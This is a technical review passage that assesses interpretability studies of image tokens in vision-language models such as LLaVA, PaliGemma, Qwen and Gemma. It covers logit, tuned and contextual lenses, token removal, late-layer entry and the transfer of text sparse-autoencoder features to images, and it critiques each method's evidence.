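The language model evidently makes little use of the order of image tokens on these tests, but the tokens' length may not be the reason. CLIP adds position information to each patch before its first layer, so a token can still carry its original location after the sequence is shuffled.

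The benchmarks may also require little knowledge of position. When Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA with all 576 image tokens averaged into one, which removes their order, scores on GQA, POPE and CV-Bench 2D fell by at most 8.5%. The shuffling experiment also used only tokens with large norms, so there is no small-norm result to compare it with. Shuffling the normalised model's tokens as well would be a more direct test. If large norms suppress positional information, shuffling should hurt that model more.

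### Swapping image tokens for words

Rescaling a token changes its length but not its direction. In *BASIC*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed both by replacing each of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens with the text embedding that had the highest cosine similarity to it. They then asked the model to describe the picture from these text embeddings alone.

For a photograph of a clock tower, the nearest entries included "Tower", "clock", "stone" and "tree". With the swapped tokens, LLaVA described a large stone and concrete building with a prominent clock tower, but left out the two people it had mentioned with the original tokens. Two other examples lost more. LLaVA's description changed from a children's football match to people relaxing in what might be a park or a beach, and from a crowded shopping street to a busy city scene with a construction site and a tunnel.

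These are three examples without scores, but they show that some image tokens point toward words that fit the picture, and that the language model can get the gist of a picture from vectors as short as ordinary text embeddings. This is consistent with the harm from rescaling, because the language model learned from text how to process the embedding of "clock" at its normal length, whereas an image token shrunk to 1% of its length is unlike anything in its training.

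Swapping image tokens for vocabulary entries loses detail because the vocabulary is small. Choosing one of about 32,000 entries conveys at most 15 bits, so the 576 tokens of a swapped LLaVA picture hold at most about 1,080 bytes, while each original token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Much of that capacity is unused, since two students who checked 30 pictures found that only 74 of the 576 image tokens had a meaningful nearest word on average. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the information loss and the poorer descriptions.

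They suggest that language models may understand images by interpreting the words within image tokens. The swap can't establish this, because a language model that receives "tower", "clock" and "stone" among several hundred irrelevant entries could write a plausible caption from general knowledge, however it processes normal image tokens. A harder test would ask about details that the nearest words don't supply, such as the number of people. If the model answered correctly with the original tokens but not with the swapped ones, it would have to be using content that no single word captures. The clock tower caption leaves out the people, which hints at this.

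Shanbhag and colleagues studied how attention changes when text embeddings replace image tokens. For each of 100 samples, they chose eight meaningful words from the caption and found the image token most similar to each word at the input to PaliGemma-3B. They then replaced those eight tokens, out of 1,024 in the image, with the embeddings of the words. Attention to the swapped positions rose in early, middle and late layers. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, so the rise must come from the change of modality. In their view, tokens that the vision encoder has already processed need less attention than unprocessed text embeddings.

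The swap probably changed the meaning, because the image token most similar to a word may still be only faintly similar to it, especially if the caption mentions something that no single patch shows. The swap also changes the vector's length and direction, and the inserted word may stand out because its neighbours are all image tokens. Queries may also fit text keys better, as Zheng and colleagues proposed for LLaVA. Inserting unrelated words at the same positions would help separate these explanations, since an equal rise in attention would mean that the match in meaning played no part.

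The study is also small. Shanbhag and colleagues list as limitations their 100 to 200 samples per analysis, the modest size of their models and the lack of retraining experiments. Their results give reason to suspect that replacing image vectors with text vectors changes how a model distributes attention, but they are not yet good evidence for why image tokens normally receive less attention.

### Removing tokens and skipping layers

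Deleting image tokens shows which ones a model needs. Fan and colleagues deleted the sink tokens and the dead tokens, the large cluster that is nearly the same in every picture, from LLaVA-1.5. They also retrained versions of the model in which image tokens skip the language model's first layers. In the table, "locating objects" means finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes, and the average is over the four groups of tests.

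| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | Retrained | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Remove sink tokens | no | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| Remove dead tokens | no | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| Remove as many other tokens | no | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| Enter at layer 4 | yes | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
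| Enter at layer 6 | yes | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Enter at layer 8 | yes | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Enter at layer 10 | yes | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

Removing the sink tokens made almost no difference. The attention they had received moved to similar sink tokens in the text of the system prompt. Removing the dead tokens raised scores for locating objects by 3.7 points and left the other groups almost unchanged. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered scores by 5.5 points for locating objects and 2.6 points for reading text.

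Fan and colleagues also tested whether the language model needs to process image tokens. They retrained LLaVA with either the attention updates or the feed-forward updates switched off at image positions, while text positions could still read from them. Hallucination scores rose slightly in both versions, and scores for reading text fell from 36.9 to 35.4. For locating objects, one version fell from 54.0 to 50.6 and the other to 37.2. The main results list the larger drop under switching off attention, but the detailed results in the appendix list it under switching off the feed-forward updates, so it's uncertain which matters more. Because each version kept one kind of update, the scores don't support the introduction's broader claim that a model can bypass both with little loss.

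Having image tokens enter late worked best at layers 4 to 6, where scores for locating objects improved by two to three points. With entry at layer 8, those scores were below the original, and at layer 10 scores in all four groups were. Fan and colleagues describe this as evidence that image tokens fit the middle layers, but LLaVA's language model has 32 layers, so even layer 10 is less than a third of the way through. The averages also don't show that results on general questions were mixed. With entry at layer 6, MMBench rose from 64.1 to 66.2 while MME fell from 1,507 to 1,413.

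These models were retrained, so the projector could learn to produce whatever vectors suited the new entry point. The results show that image tokens don't need to pass through the first few layers, but they don't show that the original model's tokens already match text vectors at layer 5. Showing that would require inserting the original tokens at that layer without retraining.

Shanbhag and colleagues did move vectors between layers without retraining, in PaliGemma-3B. They saved the vectors from layers 2 to 4 and used them to overwrite those at layers 15 to 17, the last three, first at the image positions and then at the text positions. They measured the effect on the next word with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

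$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

where $P_j$ is the normal probability of vocabulary entry $j$ and $Q_j$ is its probability after the change. The average divergence was 0.20 for image positions and 34.23 for text positions. They conclude that image vectors hardly change between the early and late layers, while text vectors depend on processing at every depth.

Most of this contrast arises because the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last text position. Overwriting late text vectors replaces that vector with an unfinished one. Late image vectors can affect the prediction only if a text position attends to them in the few remaining layers, and after the last layer they can't affect it at all. We would therefore expect a small divergence even if the image vectors had changed a great deal, provided the text positions already contained the image information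 needed for the answer. Overwriting image vectors in the middle layers with the same early ones had a larger effect, with an average divergence of 0.89. This suggests that the changes to image vectors in the early layers matter to PaliGemma's answers at the depth where information is still passing from image to text positions.

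## Tests of methods that translate image tokens into words

The logit lens, which uses the model's output layer to turn a vector into word scores, was the first text-based tool that researchers widely tried on image tokens. Neo and colleagues used it on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photographs, each containing an object that filled about a sixth of the picture. For every patch on the object, they checked whether the top-scoring word was the object's name. In the best layer for each picture, it was for 23.7% of these patches. That layer was usually a late one, 25.7 out of 33 on average. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work on a new picture, since someone using it wouldn't know which layer to choose.

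Some of the words were more specific than the object's name. The lens translated patches of a patterned sweater as "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross". Neo and colleagues were surprised that the lens worked, because LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at an image position.

The lens was also less decisive on images than on text. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, measured the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the vocabulary,

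$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

which is low when one word gets nearly all the probability and high when many words share it. In LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, entropy tended to be higher for image tokens than for text tokens at every layer, across five kinds of picture that included medical scans and satellite photographs. For one image token from an aerial view of New York, the top candidate at the output layer was the end-of-text marker, with a probability below 40%. Two place names, "Hermann" and "Baltimore", had appeared among the leading candidates.

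Huo and colleagues suggest that an image token is a mixture of concepts instead of a single word. But the model was never trained to predict a word at these positions, which would also leave the probabilities spread out. Entropy can't distinguish between the two explanations, and the right word can still be the most probable one in a flat distribution.

### Comparing image tokens with words in sentences

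Krojer and colleagues argue that earlier work compared image tokens with the wrong vectors. The embedding lens uses the input table and the logit lens uses the output layer, but most of a language model's processing happens between the two. Their contextual lens, LatentLens, therefore compares image tokens with the vectors of words in the context of sentences. These sentences come from Visual Genome, a collection of short descriptions of regions in photographs.

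The researchers tested all three lenses on fifteen models. They built nine of these by combining each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and training only the projector. The other six were released models. For each model and layer, they took 100 patches from 100 pictures. For each patch, they gave GPT-5 the five best words from one lens and the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. GPT-5 sorted the words into those that named something in the box, those that expressed a related idea, those that named something elsewhere in the picture and those that didn't fit. A token counted as interpretable if at least one word fit in any of the first three ways.

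Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with the contextual lens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. To check GPT-5's labels, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with it on 84.4% of them, which corrected for chance gives κ = 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The older lenses' results varied widely with the language model. In the nine controlled pairs, the embedding lens made 34% to 62% of tokens interpretable with OLMo, 20% to 50% with Llama3 and less than 20% with Qwen2. The logit lens stayed below 25% in the early layers of every pair. It reached 60% to 80% in OLMo's late layers but improved little in three of the other pairs. The contextual lens stayed between 60% and 85% almost everywhere, but dropped to about 53% in the final layer of some OLMo models.

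One reason the logit lens does badly is that the output layer predicts what comes next. In a picture containing the printed word "couch", the contextual lens returned "couch" at one image token, while the logit lens returned "potato" at the same token. "Potato" is a reasonable continuation of "couch" but a wrong description of the patch.

This also helps explain why the tuned lens did not fix the problem. At each layer, the tuned lens adds a learned correction, $\hat h = h + Wh + b$, before applying the output layer, so that the result matches the model's final probabilities. Krojer and colleagues trained the corrections on about 1.15 million image tokens. The table gives the percentage of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers.

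| Lens | OLMo with CLIP | Qwen2 with SigLIP | Llama3 with DINOv2 | Llama3 with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 34.3 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Tuned | 25.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Contextual | 72.3 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 62.3 |

In OLMo with CLIP, the tuned lens corrections helped in early layers but reduced performance by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. This doesn't show that a linear correction can't make image tokens readable, because these corrections were trained to match the model's final prediction at each image position, and the model was never trained on its predictions there. A perfect tuned lens would recover that prediction from an earlier layer, whether or not it described the patch. A correction trained to produce descriptions might do much better.

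The most surprising result is that DINOv2's tokens were consistently readable with the contextual lens, even though DINOv2 was trained on images alone. The projector can therefore connect an encoder to the language model's words even if the encoder was not trained on text. The projector can also be simple. Replacing the three-layer projector with a single matrix in OLMo with CLIP changed the share of interpretable tokens by only 0.2 points.

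The contextual lens worked even on image tokens with very large norms, as expected of a method based on cosine similarity. Some image tokens in the Llama3 and Qwen2 models had norms above 100,000, and DINOv2 produced the largest norms with every language model. Norm may matter more for the logit lens, which did best on OLMo, where the largest image token norms were about a hundredth of those in the other two language models. If layers barely change the direction of a vector with a very large norm, it may never move towards the output words. But image tokens in Qwen2 with DINOv2 also became much more readable in late layers despite their large norms, so norm can't be the whole explanation.

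### How many of the hits are luck

The test is lenient. A word counts if it fits any of nine patches, expresses a related idea or names something elsewhere in the picture, and each token gets five attempts. If each word had an independent chance $q$ of fitting, the share of interpretable tokens would be

$$1 - (1-q)^5$$

and 68% would need a $q$ of only 0.20. The five neighbours of a token tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent and the true share of fitting words is probably higher. Most of the fitting words were at least good ones. Between 65% and 75% of them named something visible in the box.

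Two experiments by Krojer and colleagues suggest how high the interpretability score can be when tokens carry little meaning. After only 100 training steps, the projector for OLMo with CLIP had learned very little, yet about 12% of tokens were already interpretable with the contextual lens. They also trained the same pair of models to answer only "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. The interpretable share fell from 72% to 38%, and none of the five nearest neighbours matched those of the captioning model. The words that still passed were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Vague words fit many pictures, so the score this test gives to tokens with little meaning may be closer to 38% than to 12%.

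Some of the contextual lens's lead could also come from its restricted vocabulary. Its store contains 26,862 distinct vocabulary entries, all taken from descriptions of photographs, while the other two lenses search the full vocabulary, which includes code fragments, punctuation and words from other languages. Limiting all three lenses to the same entries would show how much of the lead comes from this restriction.

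A larger number of reference vectors doesn't explain the contextual lens's lead. A random 0.1% of the store has far fewer vectors than the vocabulary has entries, yet with that sample the lens still reached 58%, compared with 72% for the full store, averaged over three model pairs and four layers. But the sample still consists of words that people use to describe photographs, so this result doesn't resolve the concern about word choice.

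These doubts matter most for the released models with the lowest scores. The contextual lens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D, 78% on Molmo-72B and between 55% and 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to 35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. It still scored higher on average than the other lenses on those last two models, but such low scores are hard to distinguish from those of generic words in the top-or-bottom experiment. The abstract's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in all the models studied doesn't hold for these two.

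Size alone can't be the cause, given the result for Molmo-72B. Krojer and colleagues attribute Molmo's high scores to an OLMo language model, but the published Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B are built on Qwen2. This makes the results more puzzling, because the embedding lens did worst with Qwen2 in the controlled pairs yet reached 70% on Molmo-72B. How the developers trained the whole model may matter more than which language model they started from. In OLMo with CLIP, letting the language model's weights change during training raised the contextual lens's score by 5.5 points.

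### One patch or any patch

Fan and colleagues view the embedding lens more favourably. Their version, EmbedLens, recovered object names better than the logit lens in early and middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL. They conclude that the input tokens already contain much of the information about objects.

Their main test, however, checked whether each object label in an MSCOCO picture appeared among the five nearest words of *any* image token, whereas Krojer and colleagues checked whether the words nearest to a single patch fitted that patch. A picture in LLaVA-1.5 has 576 tokens, so each label has 2,880 chances to match.

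High recall by this standard is compatible with very few readable patches. If each of the $n$ patches on an object has an independent chance $q$ of returning its name, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, this is 87%. Neighbouring patches have related contents, so the real chance is lower, but the effect is the same.

The 2% value comes from Fan and colleagues, who found that about 2% of patches inside an object's bounding box returned the annotated label at the input, rising to about 10% after the seventh layer. Among all image tokens, the share that returned the name of a labelled object never exceeded 7%. They describe object information as sparse, which fits these percentages better than it fits the high recall.

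Chance matches are also more likely when a match on any token counts. If the 2,880 words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, a given label would appear in about 9% of pictures. Real neighbours aren't random, and a common label such as "person" could appear far more often. Searching each picture's tokens for labels from other pictures would give a proper baseline for chance matches.

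The rates for single patches differ mainly because the tests accept different words.

| Study | Lens | Patches | What counts as a hit | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | embedding | inside an object's box | the annotated label is retrieved | 2% at input, 10% after layer 7 |
| Neo and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | logit | on a large object | the object's name comes first in the best layer | 23.7% |
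| Krojer and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 | contextual | random | any of five words fits the patch, its neighbours or the picture | between 55% and 62% |

A strict test undercounts the image tokens that translate into meaningful words. A patch of a cat that returns "whiskers" fails Fan and colleagues' standard but passes Krojer and colleagues'. Bounding boxes also contain background, so some patches inside a cat's box should not return "cat". The two students in the *BASIC* study accepted 13% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, which is between the strict and lenient results.

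Part of the remaining shortfall in LLaVA-1.5 may come from image tokens that carry no information about the picture. Fan and colleagues class only about 60% of its tokens as alive, and the contextual lens produces a fitting word for a similar share. The studies didn't compare the same patches, so the similar shares may be a coincidence. But Krojer and colleagues also saw two groups of image tokens in several of their models. At layer 16 of Llama3 with CLIP and Qwen2 with CLIP, the similarity between an image token and its nearest text vector clustered around 0.15 to 0.2 for one group and 0.35 to 0.4 for the other. They suggest that the groups could be background and salient content.

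These similarities show that an image token can have a readable nearest word without being close to it. A cosine of 0.4 is an angle of 66°, so most of the image token's vector is perpendicular to the word's. The match is still much better than random, because the best match among a few hundred thousand random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.08. The modality gap, measured as an angle, remains large even though the ranking of words is often right.

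### Why middle layers give the best match

Because the contextual lens stores text vectors from several layers, Krojer and colleagues could see which layer each image token matched best. For image tokens at the input, most of the nearest neighbours came from layer 8 in OLMo with SigLIP and layer 16 in Qwen2 with SigLIP, rather than from early layers. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. They also found it in all six released models, though in Qwen2-VL-7B the match was only with layer 4.

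Their explanation, like the one Shanbhag and colleagues gave for the slow change of image tokens, is that the image encoder has already done the processing that early layers do for text. An image token therefore starts out resembling a word that already has a context.

The changes in the vectors from layer to layer fit this account. In the controlled models, a text token's similarity to its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while an image token's often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, where training had also changed the language model, the image tokens' similarity to their input vectors eventually fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

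However, a layer can win the comparison without having better matches in meaning. Write each text vector at layer $m$ as $r = c_m + r'$, where $c_m$ is the average of that layer's text vectors. Its similarity to an image token $h$ is then

$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot c_m + h \cdot r'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert r \rVert}$$

The term $h \cdot c_m$ is the same for every word in the layer. If image tokens point partly towards the average text vector of layer 16, all of that layer's words score higher, including the wrong ones. Krojer and colleagues checked that a few extreme components weren't driving the similarities, but that check would miss a direction spread over thousands of components.

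Some of the patterns look like such a head start. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, image tokens from every layer matched text layer 16 best, and image tokens in the Llama3 models also tended to match one constant layer. But in OLMo with SigLIP, the best-matching text layer moved with the image token's own layer from about layer 8 onwards, which is harder to explain by a fixed head start. Subtracting each layer's average before comparing would separate the two possibilities. The words would remain useful either way, because a head start shared by a whole layer barely changes their order within it.

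Fan and colleagues also place image tokens in the middle layers, but they base this on length, so the two findings support each other less than their wording suggests. In their late-entry models, the share of patches that returned the right label at the point of entry was nearly the same as in the original LLaVA-1.5, even though the projector had learned to feed a later layer directly and its output might have been expected to carry clearer object information.

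### Repairing the logit lens

If the logit lens fails because image tokens share directions that favour irrelevant words, removing those directions should help. Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, tried a version of this. They collected the vectors of caption tokens and computed the directions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ along which these vary most, their top principal components. They then changed each image vector $v$ to

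$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big((v - \mu_{\text{txt}}) \cdot c_i\big)\, c_i$$

where $\mu_{\text{txt}}$ is the average caption vector. In their fine-tuning experiments, $K$ was 2.

The formula gives every image token the average text value along each chosen direction, since $v' \cdot c_i = \mu_{\text{txt}} \cdot c_i$. This differs slightly from Saini and colleagues' description of it as projecting out the text component, because it removes the differences between image tokens along these directions but leaves a constant. In the logit lens, these directions can therefore no longer favour one word at one patch and a different word at another.

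In their examples, late-layer patches that had given commas, "a" or "in" gave "bench", "doorway" and "refrigerator" after the change. Another patch went from an empty string to a meaningless symbol. The examples cover eleven patches from four pictures, with no count over a larger set, so it's unclear how often the change works.

The effect on captions is better documented. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 35.2% to 29.8% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. LLaVA's captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present (75.1% instead of 77.9%), so some of its improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. The share of present objects mentioned in Qwen's captions rose slightly, from 67.1% to 67.5%.

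Saini and colleagues conclude that image tokens are too close to text. This is compatible with a modality gap, because their alignment score measures how much of an image vector lies within the space that the main text directions span. An image vector that lies entirely within that space has a high score but can still be at a large angle to the nearest word. For example, if two words are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (−1, −1, 0) lies in their plane but points away from both.

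They also report that linear probes found objects more easily after the change. Deleting two directions from a vector can't add information to it, and an ideal probe could have ignored them, so this result doesn't show that the two directions had been overwriting image information. The likelier explanations are that their regularised probe became easier to fit or that later layers processed the changed vectors differently.

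Another approach is to train the model so that the logit lens gives the right words. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* starts from the observation that the lens often works poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. The method uses pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects. For a word $v$ such as "cat", with $P'$ the set of patches inside the cat's box and $P$ the set of all patches, it adds the loss

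$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = \frac{1}{|P'|}\sum_{s \in P'} -\log p(v \mid h_s) \;+\; \frac{1}{|P \setminus P'|}\sum_{s \notin P'} -\log\big(1 - p(v \mid h_s)\big)$$

where $p(v \mid h_s)$ is the logit lens's probability for "cat" at patch $s$ in the last layer. The first term rewards "cat" inside the box and the second penalises it outside. Training minimises the usual next-word loss plus half of this one. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B then gave sharper maps of where objects were. They also did better on tests of grounding and hallucination and kept their performance on general questions about pictures.

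Unlike ordinary training, this loss acts on each patch directly. For a patch inside the box, the gradient step moves $h_s$ in the direction

$$u_v - \sum_j p_j u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the output vector of word $j$. This moves the patch's vector towards "cat" and away from the words that the lens currently prefers.

It's less clear whether a reading trained this way still shows what the model uses. The loss applies to the output of the last layer, and the model doesn't use the image vectors after that point. The last layer's feed-forward network could in principle write "cat" into the right patches without affecting the answer. The better hallucination scores suggest that training also improved earlier layers, since the gradient passes back through them. But boxes give the model extra information about where objects are, which could improve its answers whether or not the map reflects how it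 reaches them.

The labels are also cruder than they appear from the maps. The method labels every patch in the box around a cat as "cat", including those that show the carpet behind it. For a phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", it applies the loss separately to "woman", "blue" and "shirt" at every patch in the woman's box, so even the patches on her face are trained to produce "blue". Because the lens's probabilities sum to 1, the loss is lowest when each word gets a third. A map trained on such labels may be good at locating objects but poor at identifying what is in a particular patch.

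### Readable words and used information

A lens can find the right word in a vector that the model ignores. Krojer and colleagues state that they didn't study whether the readings affect what the model does, and their DINOv2 results suggest caution because more readable tokens did not come with better captions. Llama3's image tokens were more readable with DINOv2 than with SigLIP (77% against 62%). But across the three language models, captions from DINOv2 models scored 4.4 out of 10, while those from CLIP and SigLIP models averaged 6.8.

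Neo and colleagues found a more direct case in a picture of apples, where the logit lens showed number words at background patches, as though these tokens held a count. Replacing the tokens didn't change LLaVA's description. The number words still appeared in the lens, so they can't have come from the content of the replaced tokens. Neo and colleagues think the language model's own processing may have put them there.

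Their larger experiment shows that object positions do matter. They replaced the tokens on an object, plus a border one token wide, with the average image token. This replaced 33 tokens on average. LLaVA-1.5 then stopped naming the object in 72% of the pictures where it had named it before. Replacing 40 random tokens made it stop in 2% of them, and replacing 40 tokens chosen by a standard method for estimating importance made it stop in 49%.

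The LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, which suggests they come from about 40 pictures, although the filtered dataset had 4,318. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, gave similar results, and its percentages imply several hundred pictures. It stopped naming the object in 83% of cases, compared with 9% for random tokens.

The replacement shows that the model uses information at those positions, but it removes everything specific to the patch, whether or not a lens can translate it into words. Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from the object tokens and the tokens bordering them to the last position in the prompt, where LLaVA forms its answer. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82% of its original level, the largest drop for any group of about ten layers. The logit lens output was most readable at about layer 26, after much of this transfer.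 The words it shows there may be partly a by-product of processing that continues at image positions after the information needed for the answer has reached the last position.

Conversely, the model can use information that the lens doesn't find where one would look. Fan and colleagues showed LLaVA a digit "9" on a coloured background and asked for the digit's colour. The embedding lens found nothing related to green at the digit's position in any layer, but the model answered "green", which happened to be correct. It still answered "green" when they recoloured the digit blue, but when they changed the colour around the digit, the answer changed with it. The model had taken its answer from the surroundings, and the lens's result for the digit was correct.

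A large change in a model's vectors may hardly affect its answers. When Huo and colleagues switched off the neurons in LLaVA-NeXT that responded mainly to documents, the last layer's vectors changed by 47% of their length, but the score on questions about documents fell only from 59.2 to 57.0. They conclude that the model makes little use of information specific to document images.

When the picture comes before the question, the lens also translates the tokens for a red car into the same words whether the user asks about its colour or its number plate, although the two answers require different information. The lens can at most list the information available in those tokens.

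Krojer and colleagues propose removing readable and unreadable image tokens separately to see which affect performance. Testing whether the model uses a particular word would require a narrower change, such as moving a patch's vector from the direction of "cat" to that of "dog" while leaving the rest unchanged, and checking whether the answer changes to match. Neo and colleagues mention that Jiang and colleagues used similar logit-lens findings to develop a method for reducing hallucinations, which suggests that some of these readings are connected to the model's answers.

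## Tests of feature dictionaries and steering directions learned from text

Moving an image patch's vector from "cat" to "dog" requires a direction for each concept. A sparse autoencoder contains a dictionary of thousands of such directions, called features. Researchers have published dictionaries trained on text for several open language models, with a short description of each feature. Reusing these dictionaries on images would save a lot of work. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate that relabelling the features of Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small language models, would take about half a million requests to a language model.

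### Late agreement in Gemma

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2B-it, the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B. They froze both networks throughout LLaVA-1.5's two training stages and trained only a linear projector between them. Freezing the language model prevented fine-tuning from changing the vectors that its dictionaries describe. The resulting model is usable but weak. It answered 72.6% of POPE's questions correctly, compared with 69.2% for the first LLaVA and 87% for LLaVA-1.5.

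The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B. For 5,000 examples from LLaVA-1.5's second training stage, Venhoff and colleagues computed the reconstruction error and the share of active features at each layer $l$:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{N F}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z_i \rVert_0$$

Here $N$ is the number of image tokens, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and $\lVert z_i \rVert_0$ is the number of features active for token $i$. The comparison used a text-only version of each example, which stated the answer and then asked the question. These prompts describe in words what the picture shows, so the dictionary's performance on them indicates how well it can do on similar content.

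For a third measure, Venhoff and colleagues checked the meaning of the features on 1,000 examples. They discarded features that were active on more than 5% of the pictures, or on more than 0.5% of the text that the feature descriptions came from. For each picture, they took the three strongest remaining activations across its 256 image tokens and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

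All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Before that, image tokens had larger errors and more active features than text, and the descriptions matched the pictures less often. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the early layers and fully mapped onto text features by layer 18. "Fully" is too strong, since only one of three descriptions has to be good to count as a match on the third measure. Comparing the descriptions with a different picture would show how many matches arise by chance.

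The reconstruction error depends on a vector's length as well as on how well the dictionary fits it. If a dictionary misses a tenth of a vector's squared length, the error is 10 for a vector of norm 10 and 1,000 for one of norm 100. Part of the convergence could therefore come from text vectors growing until they are about as long as image vectors. Longer vectors can also activate more features because they exceed more thresholds.

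Another possible reason for the late fit is that each dictionary describes text at only one layer. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens at the input often resemble text from the middle layers. Such a token would fit an early dictionary badly even if it fit a later one well. Applying the layer-18 dictionary to image tokens from layer 2 would test this explanation. A good fit would mean that the early tokens are already readable with the right dictionary.

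### No agreement in LLaMA

Kravets and colleagues repeated these measurements with three frozen language models and three frozen image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA). Only CLIP learned from text. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, image tokens again began to fit the text dictionaries only in the later layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, they never began to fit, as reconstruction errors and the number of active features stayed high at every layer and the feature descriptions rarely matched the picture.

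They infer that LLaMA's internal space is harder for a projector to target. But the dictionaries also differ. A separate group trained LLaMA's with another method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

Image tokens with very large norms could also explain the result, since Krojer and colleagues found extreme norms when they trained projectors for a frozen Llama3-8B, a close relative of this model. Such tokens would produce very large squared errors and activate many features even if their directions were nearly right. The contextual lens still matched most image tokens in that model to fitting words. Kravets and colleagues don't report norms, so their image tokens may still also point in directions that LLaMA's dictionaries can't represent.

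### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

To make image tokens fit from the start, Kravets and colleagues added the reconstruction error to the projector's training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \hat h^{(l)} - h^{(l)} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual next-word loss, $h^{(l)}$ is an image token's vector at layer $l$, $\hat h^{(l)}$ is its reconstruction by that layer's text dictionary, and $M$ is the first five layers. The dictionaries and the language model stay frozen, so the projector has to produce vectors that the dictionaries can already reconstruct. Five layers were chosen because this kept benchmark scores closest to the original in Gemma-2-2B while still making the features much easier to interpret.

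With this constraint, image tokens matched text in error and number of active features from the first layer, in both LLaMA and Gemma. In the first five layers, this mainly confirms that training worked, since training directly minimised the error there. The effect on the model's answers is less predictable. The table gives accuracy on GQA's questions about photographs and POPE's questions about whether an object is present.

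| Language model | Image encoder | GQA, unconstrained | GQA, constrained | POPE, unconstrained | POPE, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | CLIP | 42.95 | 41.00 | 81.60 | 79.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DINOv2 | 43.50 | 42.10 | 76.63 | 76.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | I-JEPA | 40.46 | 39.20 | 74.10 | 73.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CLIP | 49.62 | 44.16 | 83.13 | 76.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DINOv2 | 47.43 | 47.27 | 83.77 | 83.17 |
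| Gemma-2-9B | I-JEPA | 44.85 | 42.44 | 78.73 | 77.80 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | CLIP | 41.31 | 44.47 | 76.27 | 79.23 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DINOv2 | 41.03 | 51.61 | 76.63 | 84.17 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | I-JEPA | 39.64 | 44.46 | 75.60 | 77.73 |

On GQA and POPE, the constraint lowered every Gemma score and raised every LLaMA score. With DINOv2, Gemma's losses were small, and both Gemma models improved on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. CLIP with Gemma-2-9B lost the most, dropping 5.5 points on GQA and 6.7 on POPE.

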